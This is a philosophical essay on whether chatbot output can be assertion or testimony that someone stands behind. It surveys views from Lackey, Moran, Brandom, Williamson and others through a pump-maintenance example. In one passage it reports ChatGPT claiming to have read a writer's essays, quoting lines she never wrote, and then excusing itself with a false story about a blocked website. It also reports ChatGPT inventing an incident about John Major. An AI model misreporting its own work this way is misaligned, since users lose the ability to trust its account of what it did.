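# Can AI-generated text count as testimony that someone stands behind?

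## What does it mean to stand behind a statement?

In philosophy, testimony is the act of telling others, in speech or in writing, that something is so, as a source they can learn it from. Courtroom evidence is a small part of it. People know their own birthdays by testimony, along with most of what they know about history, medicine and geography. Usually somebody stands behind what a hearer learns this way. The hearer can ask the speaker how she knows, expects her to give reasons or take the statement back, and may blame her if she made it carelessly.

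Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text that looks like testimony. A chatbot's answer about a machine part reads much like a fitter's. Philosophers disagree about whether the model, the company that made it, the person who used it, or nobody stands behind such an answer. Robin Hill, a computer scientist writing in Communications of the ACM, asked whether the testifier behind a chatbot's answer must be human or a single individual, or whether it could be the collective of people whose writing went into the model. Making progress on these questions requires some distinctions that philosophers drew with human speakers in mind.

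### Testimony, assertion and telling

To assert something is to present it as true. Whether a speaker has done so depends on how they use the words, and grammar alone does not show it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* gives an example in the spirit of the logician Gottlob Frege: "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street." Someone who says this utters the words "it is raining" without asserting that it is raining. An actor who announces on stage that he is in the biology department does not assert it either, even though he speaks a complete sentence. Questions, guesses, jokes and quotations can also contain the same words as an assertion.

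Telling also needs a hearer. If Bill says that the station is closed, believing that Lisa is still in the room when she has already left, he has asserted that it is closed but has not told her. In the plainest sense, telling is asserting something to someone who takes it in. Some philosophers require more. On Edward Hinchman's definition, the hearer must recognise that the speaker intends to give her a reason to believe the statement, and intends her to get that reason directly from recognising this intention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Assertion*, Elizabeth Fricker reserves "tellings" for assertions meant to let the hearer know what the speaker already knows.

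The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* compares wide and narrow definitions of testimony. Under C. A. J. Coady's narrow definition, a statement counts as testimony only if it is evidence and the speaker offers it as evidence, if the speaker has the competence or credentials to state the matter truly, and if the statement bears on an open question for people who need evidence about it. Critics reply that this rules out bad testimony. If a man known for talking nonsense tells you that humans spontaneously combust all the time, he has still testified, even though his word is not evidence.

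Jennifer Lackey defines testimony in two senses. In the speaker's sense, a person testifies by performing an act of communication with which they reasonably intend to convey some information. In the hearer's sense, the hearer need only reasonably take the act as conveying that information. The hearer's sense seems to fit chatbots because it requires no intention to inform, but it still requires an act of communication, and whether a program performs one is part of the dispute.

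A thermometer that reads four degrees gives you a reason to believe that it is four degrees, because the liquid in the tube expands with heat. A fingerprint on the counter is evidence that someone was in the shop, whether or not he wanted to leave it there. A speaker's word seems to work differently. Richard Moran argues in *Getting Told and Being Believed* that telling gives a different kind of reason from ordinary evidence, because the speaker openly assumes responsibility for the truth of what she says. She has to do this freely. Moran writes that her word has that value for the hearer "only as a free declaration", in a passage quoted in Lawlor's review of his later book.

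The difference also shows in how people react to failure. Álvarez and Espinosa (2024), in *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios producidos por IA*, compare a broken speedometer with a health professional who misses a common disease. The speedometer lets the driver down only as a tool can, but the patient can reproach the professional. On their account, people rely on instruments and trust other people, and trust brings an expectation that the other person will respond to being depended on.

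Words can also serve as signs. A doctor who hears a patient insist in slurred speech that he feels fine learns something from the slurring without believing the patient. Similarly, Hill suggests that a chatbot's answer at least indicates what a lot of people say on the topic. A reader could learn this useful information without taking anyone's word for it.

### Does a hearer need evidence about the speaker?

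Few philosophers doubt that people gain knowledge from testimony. Gelfert (2018) explains in *Testimony* that they disagree about how and when this happens. The oldest part of the debate is about what a hearer must contribute.

David Hume wrote in 1748 that our confidence in reports comes from "no other principle than our observation of the veracity of human testimony". Philosophers who follow him are called reductionists, because they reduce the authority of testimony to that of perception, memory and inference. If a friend says he has a new puppy, for example, a hearer can infer that he probably does, because such reports have mostly been true before. For a reductionist, a hearer may believe testimony only if she has positive reasons to think it reliable, and those reasons cannot rest on more testimony. She must also have no defeater, which is information that removes or weakens her justification,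 such as the fact that the speaker was guessing.

Global reductionists hold that a person needs reasons to think testimony in general is reliable before she relies on it. Coady objected that nobody could collect those reasons. If I check Alice's reports against Bill's, I then need to check Bill's against Carly's, and the checking either leads back to Alice or never ends. Nobody has time to confirm a fair sample of history, biology and medicine in person, either. Fricker added that a general average would be of little use anyway, because people are far more accurate about their own taste in music than about politics.

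Local reductionists such as Fricker require only reasons to trust this speaker, on this subject, on this occasion. That avoids the circularity, since I can visit my friend and look at the puppy. But the view has other problems. Three-year-olds seem to learn from their parents without having had any chance to test them. Most people would also say that a traveller may believe a stranger's directions to her hotel, though she knows almost nothing about the stranger. Tim Kenyon has replied that such a situation contains more information than it seems to, but this helps less with the three-year-old than with the traveller.

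Anti-reductionists hold that a hearer has a default right to believe what people tell her, and loses it only when she has a defeater, such as a reason to think the speaker is wrong. The view is usually traced to Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary, and Coady is a modern defender. Reid thought that humans naturally tend to accept what others say. *Refining Reid's principle of credulity* describes this tendency as unlimited in children and as something people learn to resist as they grow up. Reid compared testimony with perception. People may believe their eyes without first proving that they work, and he saw no reason to hold a neighbour's word to a stricter standard.

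The standard objection to this position is that it permits gullibility. Lackey imagines aliens who drop a notebook, apparently written in English, saying that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. The finder has no defeater, but she also has no idea whether the aliens are truthful, or whether they keep diaries or write stories. It seems irrational for her to believe the notebook, which is a serious problem for a default right meant to cover any text. Lackey's own position combines elements of both camps. It requires the hearer to have enough reason that her reliance is not irrational, and it requires the speaker to be reliable in fact.

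Reid's argument assumes that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth as well as to believe it, and a defender of the default right cannot simply assume the same of a program. Hume's approach applies to programs more easily, because a reader can in principle observe how often a program is right, though she will seldom have done so for the question at hand. She is in a better position than the notebook's finder, since she knows something about chatbots, but it is not obvious that her position is as good as the traveller's.

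### Answerability and liability

A speaker's responsibility for what she says is distinct from evidence about her accuracy. Philosophers often describe that responsibility as a "commitment" to the truth of what one asserts, a view that Marsili, in *The definition of assertion*, calls influential. The word "commitment" covers two burdens.

The American philosopher C. S. Peirce compared assertion to swearing an affidavit before a notary, which exposes a person to penalties if the statement is false. He thought that everyday assertion also carries a penalty, though an unwritten one, mainly the loss of the speaker's reputation for truthfulness. For Robert Brandom, by contrast, a person who asserts something gives others a licence to repeat it and build on it, and takes on a duty to justify it when they challenge her. If the challenge is fair, she must give grounds for the claim, show that the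 challenge fails, or withdraw the claim.

Brandom's duty is the core of answerability, which is what it means to stand behind a statement: being open to questions about it, having to give reasons or withdraw it, and being open to blame if one made it carelessly. Liability means having to bear the cost if the statement is false, whether or not one checked it or could give reasons for it. (Peirce allowed a speaker to escape with a sufficient excuse. A contract or a statute may be less forgiving.)

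Some philosophers think that accepting the consequences of being wrong brings with it a duty to give reasons. Shapiro (2018) doubts this in *Commitment Accounts of Assertion*. Suppose that after some detective work I declare that I will eat my hat if Smith turns out not to be guilty. If you produce a purported proof of Smith's innocence, I have to explain what is wrong with it or eat my hat. But if you merely ask for my reasons for thinking him guilty, it is not clear that I owe you any. I can say "just wait and you'll see" without losing credibility. A bet is similar, and Peirce himself did not count accepting a wager as asserting anything. Likewise, an insurer may have to pay for damage caused by a wrong instruction in a manual, though nobody would ask the insurer where the instruction came from.

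It is just as common for someone to be answerable for a statement without being liable for it. A junior colleague who gives a figure at a meeting has to say where she got it, and withdraw it if the source turns out to be bad. But if she checked it properly and it was still wrong, she doesn't have to pay for any resulting loss. So knowing who is liable for a false statement does not tell us who can defend it, and someone able to defend it may not have the money to pay damages.

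Three accounts differ over how much of this matters to a hearer. According to the assurance view, testimony gives a reason to believe because the speaker gives her word and takes responsibility for the truth of what she says. Without that assurance, the hearer may still have evidence, but only the kind a thermometer provides.

Reliabilists about testimony hold that a belief based on words is justified when the process that produced the words, and the hearer's acceptance of them, reliably lead to truth. For reliabilists, a speaker's willingness to answer questions matters only to the extent that it makes the process more reliable.

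Norm-of-assertion accounts start from a rule about when it is proper to assert something, such as only when one knows it. Someone who breaks the rule still makes an assertion, although an improper one, while an act the rule does not apply to is not an assertion.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete.

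The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, developers run the model over a very large body of writing and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the token that came next. This stage rewards accurate prediction whether or not the text is true, and a common mistake can be as easy to predict as a fact. But knowing the technical facts helps in predicting the next word of a technical manual, and models learn many facts this way.

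After that, developers usually train the model further. They show it examples of good answers, then have it produce its own, which people, other models or automatic checks score. Each round of training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Before this training, the model might continue a question about a pump with three more questions, as on a web forum. Afterwards it answers, and it may ask which pump the user has or say that it does not know. Training can reward correctness directly when a check can establish what is correct, as with a sum or a piece of code; otherwise it rewards what the scorers take to be correct. The model still produces tokens in the same way, but many systems now let it search documents first, so the text it continues may include the relevant page of a manual.

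### One sentence by four routes

Suppose a language model generated the sentence "This pump must not run dry for more than two minutes," and nobody checked it against the pump's test results. Many pumps depend on the liquid passing through them to cool and lubricate their seals, so a limit that is too long can ruin the pump.

A woman with a pump in her cellar might ask a general-purpose chatbot a question and get the sentence in reply. Or an engineer at the manufacturer might have a model draft the maintenance manual, paste the sentence in unchecked and sign the manual, where a customer then reads it. Or the customer might ask the support bot on the manufacturer's website, which replies with the sentence under the company's name and logo.

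In the last route, a supplier and a buyer both use AI agents, which are language models set up to carry out many steps of work with little or no human review. The supplier's agent sends the sentence to the buyer's agent, which enters the figure of two minutes in a maintenance schedule. Each agent works on behalf of a principal, in this case the firm that uses it. Perhaps nobody at either firm sees the figure until a technician follows it.

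The words are the same each time, and they may be equally likely to be true. But the cases differ in whom a reader could ask where the two minutes came from, who would have to withdraw the figure if there was no good answer, and who would pay for a new pump. If the seal burns out after ninety seconds, who, if anyone, stood behind the sentence?

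## Does a language model assert anything?

The woman with the pump in her cellar is the hardest of the four cases, because nobody but the chatbot seems to have told her anything. No engineer signed the sentence about the two minutes, and no manufacturer put its logo above it. If the chatbot asserted the sentence, then the chatbot might stand behind it. Otherwise she has to look for somebody else who does, and there may be nobody.

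### The case for saying yes

Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, examine the claim that chatbots can make assertions and that some of their current output qualifies. They do not endorse the claim but think it deserves a serious hearing.

One argument that language models make assertions is based on the function of their outputs. A heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping explains why animals have hearts. A model that has only learned to predict the next token has, at most, the function of producing likely text. But developers then train it to give correct answers, and people keep using it because the answers inform them often enough. Informing people is therefore part of why these systems exist, and on many accounts assertion is speech that aims at truth.

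Chatbots also switch between fiction and factual answers. If a user asks for a story about a plumber, the chatbot may write that a pump ran dry for a week without damage, which is acceptable in fiction. The same words would be an error in reply to a question about maintenance. Researchers who speak of a model "hallucinating" assume this difference, since they mean that it presents a falsehood as fact.

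Williams and Bayne's remaining reason is how chatbots behave under challenge. Chatbots usually explain a claim when a user questions it, avoid contradicting it in the next line, and withdraw it when the user shows that it has no support. That is much of what Brandom expects of a speaker. But a chatbot can defend an error as fluently as it made it. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, discuss a 2025 exchange in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays for a literary agent. It praised essays that it had not retrieved. When she asked whether it was really reading them, it replied that it was, "every word", and quoted lines she had never written. Later it took this back, as a speaker should, but the explanation it gave was false. It said that one website had blocked its access, which implied that it had read the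 essays on another site, and it had not read those either.

Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller give a shorter argument for machine assertion, which Almotahari (2025) quotes and tries to answer in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*. Suppose an airport employee announces over the loudspeaker that a flight has changed gates, and the next day a computer makes the same announcement over the same loudspeaker. The message has the same function, passengers learn from it in the same way, and it seems the same to them. Since the employee's announcement was an assertion, Freiman and Miller argue, the computer's should count as one too.

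At the airport, unlike in the cellar, people decided what the computer should announce and when, so passengers can take the airport to be speaking on both days. Stone and Stojnić say similarly that the words on station signs and in form letters from banks get their meaning from the people who designed the system to report certain data. But no designer chose the form or content of a chatbot's reply.

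In 2021, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever called existing theories of assertion "parochial" and "too anthropocentric", meaning that philosophers had built them around incidental features of human talk. They predicted that a more abstract notion would fit machine-learning systems. By 2025 they were defending what they call the Whole Hog Thesis, the view that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent that makes assertions and has beliefs and desires. They start from the way people ordinarily describe chatbots and think philosophers should be slow to reject those descriptions.

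Williams and Bayne reply that the 2021 book neither supplies the more abstract theory nor shows that such a theory would be better than its rivals. Stone and Stojnić complain that the later work doesn't explain what a communicative intention would be in a system like ChatGPT. Still, Cappelen and Dever's charge is a useful test for the objections to chatbot assertion, because a requirement on assertion should do more than describe the creatures that have made assertions so far.

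### Do the words mean anything?

An assertion must have content. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that chatbot output has none, because words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produced them had the right intentions, and language models have no such intentions.

In their main example, a woman called Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is the kind of bat used in sport. They think most people would judge that Sita said something false, even though her hearers would more naturally interpret her words in a way that makes them true. So her intention must have helped to determine what "bat" meant.

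They extend the point to all words. Any string of letters could belong to endlessly many possible languages, and only a speaker's attitudes tie it to one of them. For example, "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Toronto but may be about a car in London. The attitudes need not be conscious, as long as the speaker's concepts match her words and her thoughts explain what she says.

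Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that nothing in a language model's network marks its numbers as standing for words. The software cuts text into tokens without regard to meaning, and it gives "bat" the same code whether the writer meant the animal or the baseball bat. The same type of network can also process proteins or brain scans.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think the reader supplies the meaning of a chatbot's output. If an ant's trail in the sand happened to look like Sita's sentence, a passer-by would read it as English but would readily agree that the trail itself meant nothing. They call the meaning a reader adds "ersatz meaning". They think people often gain knowledge by adding it to a chatbot's output, but they conclude that the output is not testimony.

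Stone and Stojnić agree that there are strong reasons to think chatbots lack communicative intentions, but they deny that meaning depends on such intentions, even for people. A quiz contestant who intends to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "rats" by a slip of the tongue, has said something false and loses the point. Her words kept their ordinary meaning, though she intended neither the word "rats" nor the claim. Similarly, if a doctor means to remind his child about a test at four o'clock but texts a nurse by mistake, and the nurse carries out a test at four, she can fairly say that she followed his instructions.

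On their account, whether a mark is a word depends on the process that selected it. The speaker's mind, or the program, must have selected a stored item that goes back through a chain of earlier uses to the word's origin. A wave that scratches "Spain" in the sand selects no such item, but a language model does, because in training it builds internal representations that separate words by the contexts in which people use them.

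Stone and Stojnić have the stronger argument on the technical point. A model does start with one code for "bat", but its later layers adjust that representation to fit the surrounding words, and researchers have found that the adjusted versions distinguish fine-grained senses. Stone and Stojnić's account can also explain Sita's case. She may have spoken of an animal because her mind selected the animal word, whatever else she intended.

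"This pump" is harder, because the words alone do not pick out a particular pump. Stone and Stojnić argue that rules of language settle such references too. One of their examples is "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." They report that people hear a mistake about Reagan's sex, even when the speaker makes clear that he meant Thatcher. Not every reader will share that judgement, but the pump case is easier than this example because the woman's question had already mentioned her pump.

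This only makes the chatbot's sentence true or false. Stone and Stojnić compare the chatbot to a chess program, whose outputs are chess moves even though it doesn't intentionally follow the rules. They leave open whether a chatbot itself asserts what its sentences mean.

### Understanding, belief and intention

An actor on stage can say a meaningful sentence without asserting it, so producing a meaningful sentence is not enough for assertion. Many philosophers think that a speaker must also understand the words and be able to form beliefs and intentions.

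One objection is that a system trained only on text cannot understand words such as "red" or "feathery" because it cannot know what they refer to. Williams and Bayne answer that understanding comes in degrees. A blind person can partly grasp "red", and concepts such as infinity or gene seem to depend more on inference than on the senses. Leading chatbots now also process images and sound. A chatbot that can work out why a dry seal overheats and what the owner should check afterwards at least partly understands "run dry".

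A person can assert something she does not believe, as liars do. But Bernard Williams wrote in 1973 that assertion is tied to "deciding to say something which does or does not mirror what you believe", and a machine with no beliefs cannot make that decision.

Researchers have looked inside language models for something that could play this part. As a model processes a statement, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers train small programs, called probes, to tell from these activations whether the statement is true. Early probes often succeeded, but some failed on new kinds of sentence, which suggested that they had learned to detect something other than truth.

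Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark answered this worry in 2024 with more carefully chosen statements and an intervention. In two LLaMA models, they found a direction in the activations that tracked truth. Pushing the activations along this direction made the model treat false statements as true, and pushing them the opposite way had the reverse effect.

The intervention shows that the model uses this internal difference, but not that it has full beliefs. For simple, well-known facts, what is true is also what most writers accept, so a state that tracks accepted opinion would look much the same as one that tracks truth. Truth and accepted opinion could easily differ on the running limit of one pump, about which few people have written. Marks and Tegmark also tested models much weaker than today's, so we can infer little from their result about the limits of current ones. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin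 Levinstein, who have urged caution about such findings, propose four criteria for belief in a model and treat each as a matter of degree.

There is also some evidence about intentions. In 2023 Eric Todd and colleagues found compact internal states in language models that stand for tasks, such as translating from English to Spanish or finding a word's opposite. They could make a model start a task by adding such a state, or stop by disrupting it. Williams and Bayne think these states play part of the role that intentions play in guiding action. But a state that sets a task falls far short of an intention to get somebody to believe something.

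Stone and Stojnić doubt that chatbots have anything close to an intention to inform. They argue that training rewards replies that suit the conversation, and that it may do this by favouring agreeable words, whatever they convey, rather than replies that convey a particular claim. Document search and step-by-step reasoning don't change this, in their view, because the same learned preferences select the final wording. This argument seems too quick, because how a disposition arose does not settle what it is. Evolution rewarded survival and reproduction, yet it produced animals that intend to inform each other.

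### Does an asserter need a theory of mind?

Paul Grice's influential account has a requirement similar to Hinchman's. A speaker must intend you to believe what she says, and to believe it partly because you recognise that intention. Nobody could have such an intention without some concept of belief.

Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, argues that language models have no concept of belief because they do not understand causes. He relies on the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who distinguishes observing that two things go together from intervening to bring one of them about. Church records from Murcia in Spain, covering 1600 to 1836, provide an example. The probability of rain on a given day was 71% higher if the local church had prayed for rain in the previous month:

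P(rain | prayer) > P(rain)

It does not follow that a decision to pray would make rain more likely, which Pearl would write with his "do" operator:

P(rain | do(prayer)) > P(rain)

The economists who studied the records think drought explains the correlation between prayer and rain. Drought led people to pray, and in that region a long dry spell also made rain more likely. The correlation alone would also fit the explanation that prayer causes rain, so a learner needs some causal assumptions before it sees the data. According to Pearl, standard language models start with none. Tiehen adds that understanding belief means understanding what it causes, for example that belief and desire together produce action. On this argument, a system that cannot understand causes cannot understand belief, so it cannot intend to produce a belief and cannot assert anything.

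An advantage of the argument is that Tiehen doesn't have to deny that models have intentions of any kind. But he mostly takes Pearl's claim about models for granted, and that is the claim most open to dispute. Unlike a table that only records rain and prayer, a training set includes reports of experiments and sentences stating outright that drought made people pray. People get most of their causal beliefs from such sentences too. Developers also train many recent models by letting them run code and use the results, so these models can learn from interventions.

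Tiehen recognises that models do fairly well on standard tests of tracking a character's false belief, but proposes that they do this by a different mechanism from the human one. Williams and Bayne (2024) called the models' performance brittle, but they also questioned whether assertion requires the nested intentions Grice described. Adults in ordinary conversation often get by on cruder shortcuts, and a requirement that much human talk fails is a poor reason for excluding machines.

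### Discursive respect

A defender of chatbots might concede that they lack beliefs and intentions in the strict sense, and insist that hearers still learn from them just as they learn from people. Almotahari aims his objection at this fallback position. People pass on knowledge by cooperating, he argues, and cooperation takes "discursive respect". Someone has discursive respect for a conversational partner if she is disposed to give the partner's goal its proper weight when deciding what to say, and to act accordingly. His argument has six steps:

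1. A cooperative speaker must have discursive respect.
2. Present-day language models cannot have it.
3. So they cannot speak cooperatively.
4. To assert, one must be able to pass on knowledge in the way that model cases of successful assertion do.
5. To pass on knowledge in that way, one must be able to speak cooperatively.
6. So present-day language models cannot assert.

Almotahari argues that models cannot have discursive respect because of what we owe them. You owe a friend an explanation or an apology if you walk off while she is in mid-sentence, but you owe a chatbot nothing if you close the browser tab while it is still replying. In a joint activity that depends on cooperation, respect calls for respect in return, because someone who takes it and gives none is a free rider. If the chatbot had discursive respect for you, closing the tab would therefore be at least a little unfair.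 Since closing it isn't unfair, Almotahari concludes that the chatbot has no such respect.

He adds that calling the state "quasi-respect" would not help, since anything that played the same role in a conversation would create the same obligation. He suspects that chatbots lack a certain vulnerability, in that nobody can make them feel insignificant.

An opponent should deny this premise, because it rests on a weak inference from what we owe a chatbot to what the chatbot is disposed to do. Discursive respect, as Almotahari defines it, is a disposition to weigh someone's goal and act on it. Whether the person with the goal owes anything in return depends on whether she can wrong whoever has the disposition. If a colleague helps you with full attention and truly does not mind if you leave halfway through, you do her no wrong by leaving, but she has still respected your goal.

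Almotahari could answer that the colleague had a claim on you and waived it, whereas a chatbot has no claim to waive. But that is a difference in moral standing, not in how either of them responds to your goals. He himself accepts that an adult can have discursive respect for a small child who owes none in return. The opponent must still show that a chatbot weighs the user's goal in some richer sense than producing the kind of reply that raters liked.

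She would have a weaker case against the claim that this way of passing on knowledge requires cooperation. Almotahari accepts that people can learn from a source that merely happens to be reliable, as they learn from a clock, but he reserves the word "assertion" for the cooperative route. He acknowledges that, as a result, very young children and some mentally disabled people do not assert in his sense. So even if every step of his argument holds, chatbots might still assert in the plainer sense of presenting a statement as true.

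### Is it bullshit?

A blunter complaint is that chatbots don't care about truth. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" for talk by someone indifferent to whether it is true. A politician who tells every town that its people make it wonderful may not be lying, because he hasn't considered whether it's true. In 2024 Michael Hicks and colleagues applied the word to ChatGPT. Frankfurt's bullshitter also hides what he is doing, which a program without intentions cannot do. They therefore described a "soft" kind of bullshit that requires only a lack of concern for truth.

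Many things lack concern for the truth without bullshitting. The wind has no such concern when it rustles the trees, but it isn't bullshitting, because it isn't saying anything. Anyone who accuses a chatbot of bullshitting therefore seems to need an argument that the chatbot says anything.

A definition that doesn't mention minds avoids this problem. Under this definition, a system bullshits "mindlessly" when it answers a factual question with a claim it has not assessed for truth. Whether a chatbot bullshits in this sense depends on how it works. In October 2023, a philosopher asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond. ChatGPT generated a story with a garden party, a misstep at the water's edge and photographers who caught the scene. A month later, the same request produced the reply that no credible source reported such an incident.

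By this standard, a chatbot that looks up the pump's manual and repeats the figure is not bullshitting, even if the manual is wrong, just as a person with bad evidence isn't. A chatbot is bullshitting if it produces "two minutes" only because such sentences often contain that phrase. The definition is less clear about what counts as an assessment. If something like Marks and Tegmark's truth direction helped determine the reply, the model might have assessed the claim without looking anything up.

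Almotahari thinks that even calling a language model a "bullshitter" may be too generous. A bullshitter knows that truth ought to govern what people assert, which is partly why we blame him. Almotahari borrows a comparison from Michael Dummett, in which someone can sort finished chess games into wins and losses but does not know that players try to win. That person would not understand winning, and Almotahari argues that language models are in the same position with truth. His argument depends on the claim that they cannot have discursive respect, so anyone who rejects his case for that claim can also reject this argument.

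### Pretence and proto-assertion

Some philosophers look for a position between the view that language models fully assert things and the view that they assert nothing. One proposal is that a company or a person speaks through the chatbot, but it is often not obvious who would be speaking through a general-purpose chatbot.

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, proposes that users are playing a game of make-believe in which a fictional character is talking to them. On this view, a chatbot's output is literally meaningless but has a meaning within the game, just as a banana can count as a dagger in a play, whatever its grower intended.

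Mallory suggests that chatbot users are absorbed, as people are at the theatre, rather than deluded. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and his secretary asked him to leave the room while she typed to it. Weizenbaum thought she was deluded. Mallory replies that if she had really believed she was talking to a new kind of mind, she would probably have worried about switching it off at night. She was more likely absorbed in the exchange and wanted privacy.

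People can learn from make-believe. Someone who imagines Italy as a boot can find the town of Crotone on its arch. Mallory says we treat pocket calculators similarly, "asking" them for sums and trusting their "answers" because the marks on the screen reliably match the results of real arithmetic.

Williams and Bayne object that Mallory's account treats chatbots as no different from calculators, except that they are more convincing props. They think that a chatbot is closer in substance to a human speaker, given what researchers have found inside language models. The account also fits the cellar example poorly, because a woman who wants to protect her pump is hardly playing a game. Mallory can reply that the woman uses the game to find out about the world. But then the system's reliability entitles her to trust the figure, and the pretence gives her no further reason to trust it. Mallory grants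 that some users do believe they are talking to a person, and that these users are mistaken.

Williams and Bayne's own proposal starts from small children. When a parent asks "What did you do today?" and a toddler says "zoo!", it is unclear whether she has asserted that she went to the zoo. She may only partly understand her words, she is still developing a sense of what her parent knows, and she is barely aware of having a reputation for truthfulness. But she is clearly doing something like what her older brother does when he says that he went to the zoo. Williams and Bayne call this "proto-assertion" and compare it to the first hesitant steps of a child who cannot quite walk.

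They group chatbots with toddlers, though the two differ in which capacities they have. A chatbot may understand many concepts better than a toddler does, and its behaviour fits the norms of assertion more closely. But it may have nothing to lose if people stop believing it. On this view, the objections to chatbot assertion mostly show that chatbots have the relevant capacities in part.

Mitchell Green and Jan Michel reject the idea of partial speech acts because they think promising, betting and asserting are "qualitative rather than quantitative notions". This is persuasive for bets, where somebody has to know whether to pay. It is less persuasive for assertion, because the capacities behind it plainly develop gradually, and it would be odd if a child went from no assertion to full assertion overnight. A more serious difficulty is that classing an utterance as proto-assertion does little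 to settle who is answerable for it. When a toddler gets something wrong, a parent is usually nearby to correct it.

### The pump in the cellar

Suppose the woman relied on the chatbot's figure and the seal burned out before the two minutes were up. Cappelen and Dever would say that the chatbot made a false assertion. Freiman and Miller would probably call the output "quasi-testimony", their term for machine output that resembles testimony and meets a similar standard of accuracy. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that the chatbot said nothing and that the woman read a false claim into a meaningless string. Stone and Stojnić would call the sentence false and leave open whether anyone asserted it.

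Almotahari and Tiehen would deny that the chatbot asserted anything, though Almotahari could allow that its outputs are useful, as a clock is, if they are right often enough. In Mallory's terms, a fictional character told the user about the limit, and she relied on it outside the fiction. Williams and Bayne would call the reply a proto-assertion.

Stone and Stojnić's view of the sentence is the best supported, since it lets us say plainly that the chatbot's answer was wrong. On whether the chatbot asserted it, the evidence favours something like Williams and Bayne's answer. Current systems have too many of the relevant capacities to be convincingly compared to a calculator, but nobody has shown that they have all of them. None of this helps the woman much with her seal. She can tell the chatbot that it was wrong, and it will probably apologise, but it is hard to see what consequences the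 mistake has for the chatbot.

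## Can a machine be held to the rules of assertion?

A customer who gets a wrong running limit from a fitter can complain that he had no right to say it. She assumes that a rule governs when someone may assert something, and that it applies to him. The chatbot apologises to the woman in the cellar in much the same words as the fitter would use. Whether it has anything to apologise for depends on whether such a rule applies to chatbots too.

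### Truth, belief or knowledge?

Philosophers have proposed several versions of the rule. One is that you should assert only what is true. A fitter who guesses "two minutes" and happens to be right follows this rule, while a more careful fitter who repeats a wrong figure from a misprinted manual breaks it. Another version is that you should assert only what you justifiably believe, which the careful fitter does and the guesser doesn't. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson defended a stricter rule, the "knowledge norm", that you should assert only what you know. Both fitters break this rule because neither knew the limit.

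Williamson's best-known argument for the knowledge norm concerns a lottery. You have one ticket in a very large lottery with a single winner. The draw has taken place, but nobody has announced the result. A friend with no inside information tells you flatly, "Your ticket did not win." He is right, and the odds gave him an excellent reason to believe it. Yet you could fairly resent the remark once you learned that he was going by the odds alone. A bigger lottery would not make the remark more proper. Williamson's explanation is that your friend did not know that the ticket had lost, however probable it was. The norm would also explain why people challenge an assertion by asking "How do you know?"

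The resentment has other possible explanations. You already knew the odds, so by speaking up your friend suggested that he had seen the result, which was misleading whatever the norm of assertion is. Mandelkern and Dorst (2022), in *Assertion Is Weak*, reject the strong norms altogether, arguing that assertion requires no more than belief does, and that belief requires only a fairly low level of confidence. Everyday talk gives them some support. If a colleague asks where Sam is at half past twelve, "He's at lunch" seems a proper answer even from someone who is going only by Sam's habits. That standard would be too low for a maintenance manual, though, so perhaps the standard depends on what the hearer will do with the answer.

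The choice of norm matters for machines because some norms require more of the speaker's mind than others. Jennifer Lackey argued in 2007 that a speaker need not believe what she asserts, as long as it would be reasonable for her to believe it and she asserts it partly for that reason. In her main example, a teacher with creationist beliefs tells her class that humans evolved from an earlier species, because she recognises that the evidence supports it. Lackey considers this a proper assertion. A system with good evidence and no beliefs would come closer to meeting Lackey's norm than Williamson's knowledge norm, since knowing something normally involves believing it.

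### When is a norm in force?

Many defenders of these norms hold that the norm is constitutive, meaning that an act is an assertion partly because it is subject to the norm. The rules of chess are constitutive of chess because without them people would only be pushing pieces of wood around, whereas speed limits are not constitutive of driving, since people drove before there were any. Peter Pagin, whom Williams and Bayne quote, says that just as nobody can play chess unless its rules are in force, nobody can make an assertion unless the norm of assertion is in force for what they say.

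An improper assertion is still an assertion, so football is in one respect a better comparison than chess. A footballer who handles the ball commits a foul but is still playing football. A dog that runs onto the pitch and knocks the ball with its paw does not commit a foul, though the ball may move in exactly the same way. Anyone who claims that a chatbot broke the norm of assertion therefore first needs to show that it is more like the player than the dog.

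Some philosophers say that a norm applies to a speaker who understands it, while others say that the speaker must intend to commit to it. If either view is right, the question is largely whether language models have understanding or intentions. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn look instead at what other people can do to a speaker who breaks the norm.

### Butlin and Viebahn's two requirements

Butlin and Viebahn (2025) say in *AI assertion* that anything capable of assertion must produce outputs with descriptive functions, meaning that part of the outputs' purpose is to describe how things are. They think training for correctness may give a model's outputs such a function, but learning to predict text does not.

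Their other requirement is sanctionability, meaning that the agents a speaker deals with must be able to sanction it, chiefly by ceasing to believe it. As Williams and Bayne describe the account, this requires that others keep track of the speaker's credibility, that the speaker is sensitive to their doing so, and that losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Butlin and Viebahn explain the need for the last condition with an imaginary thermometer that has a button people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. Its users keep track of its accuracy and it responds to their complaints, but it seems wrong to say that it asserts anything or that pressing the button punishes it. They think this is because it has nothing to lose. They conclude that even language models trained for correctness are not sanctionable, and so cannot assert.

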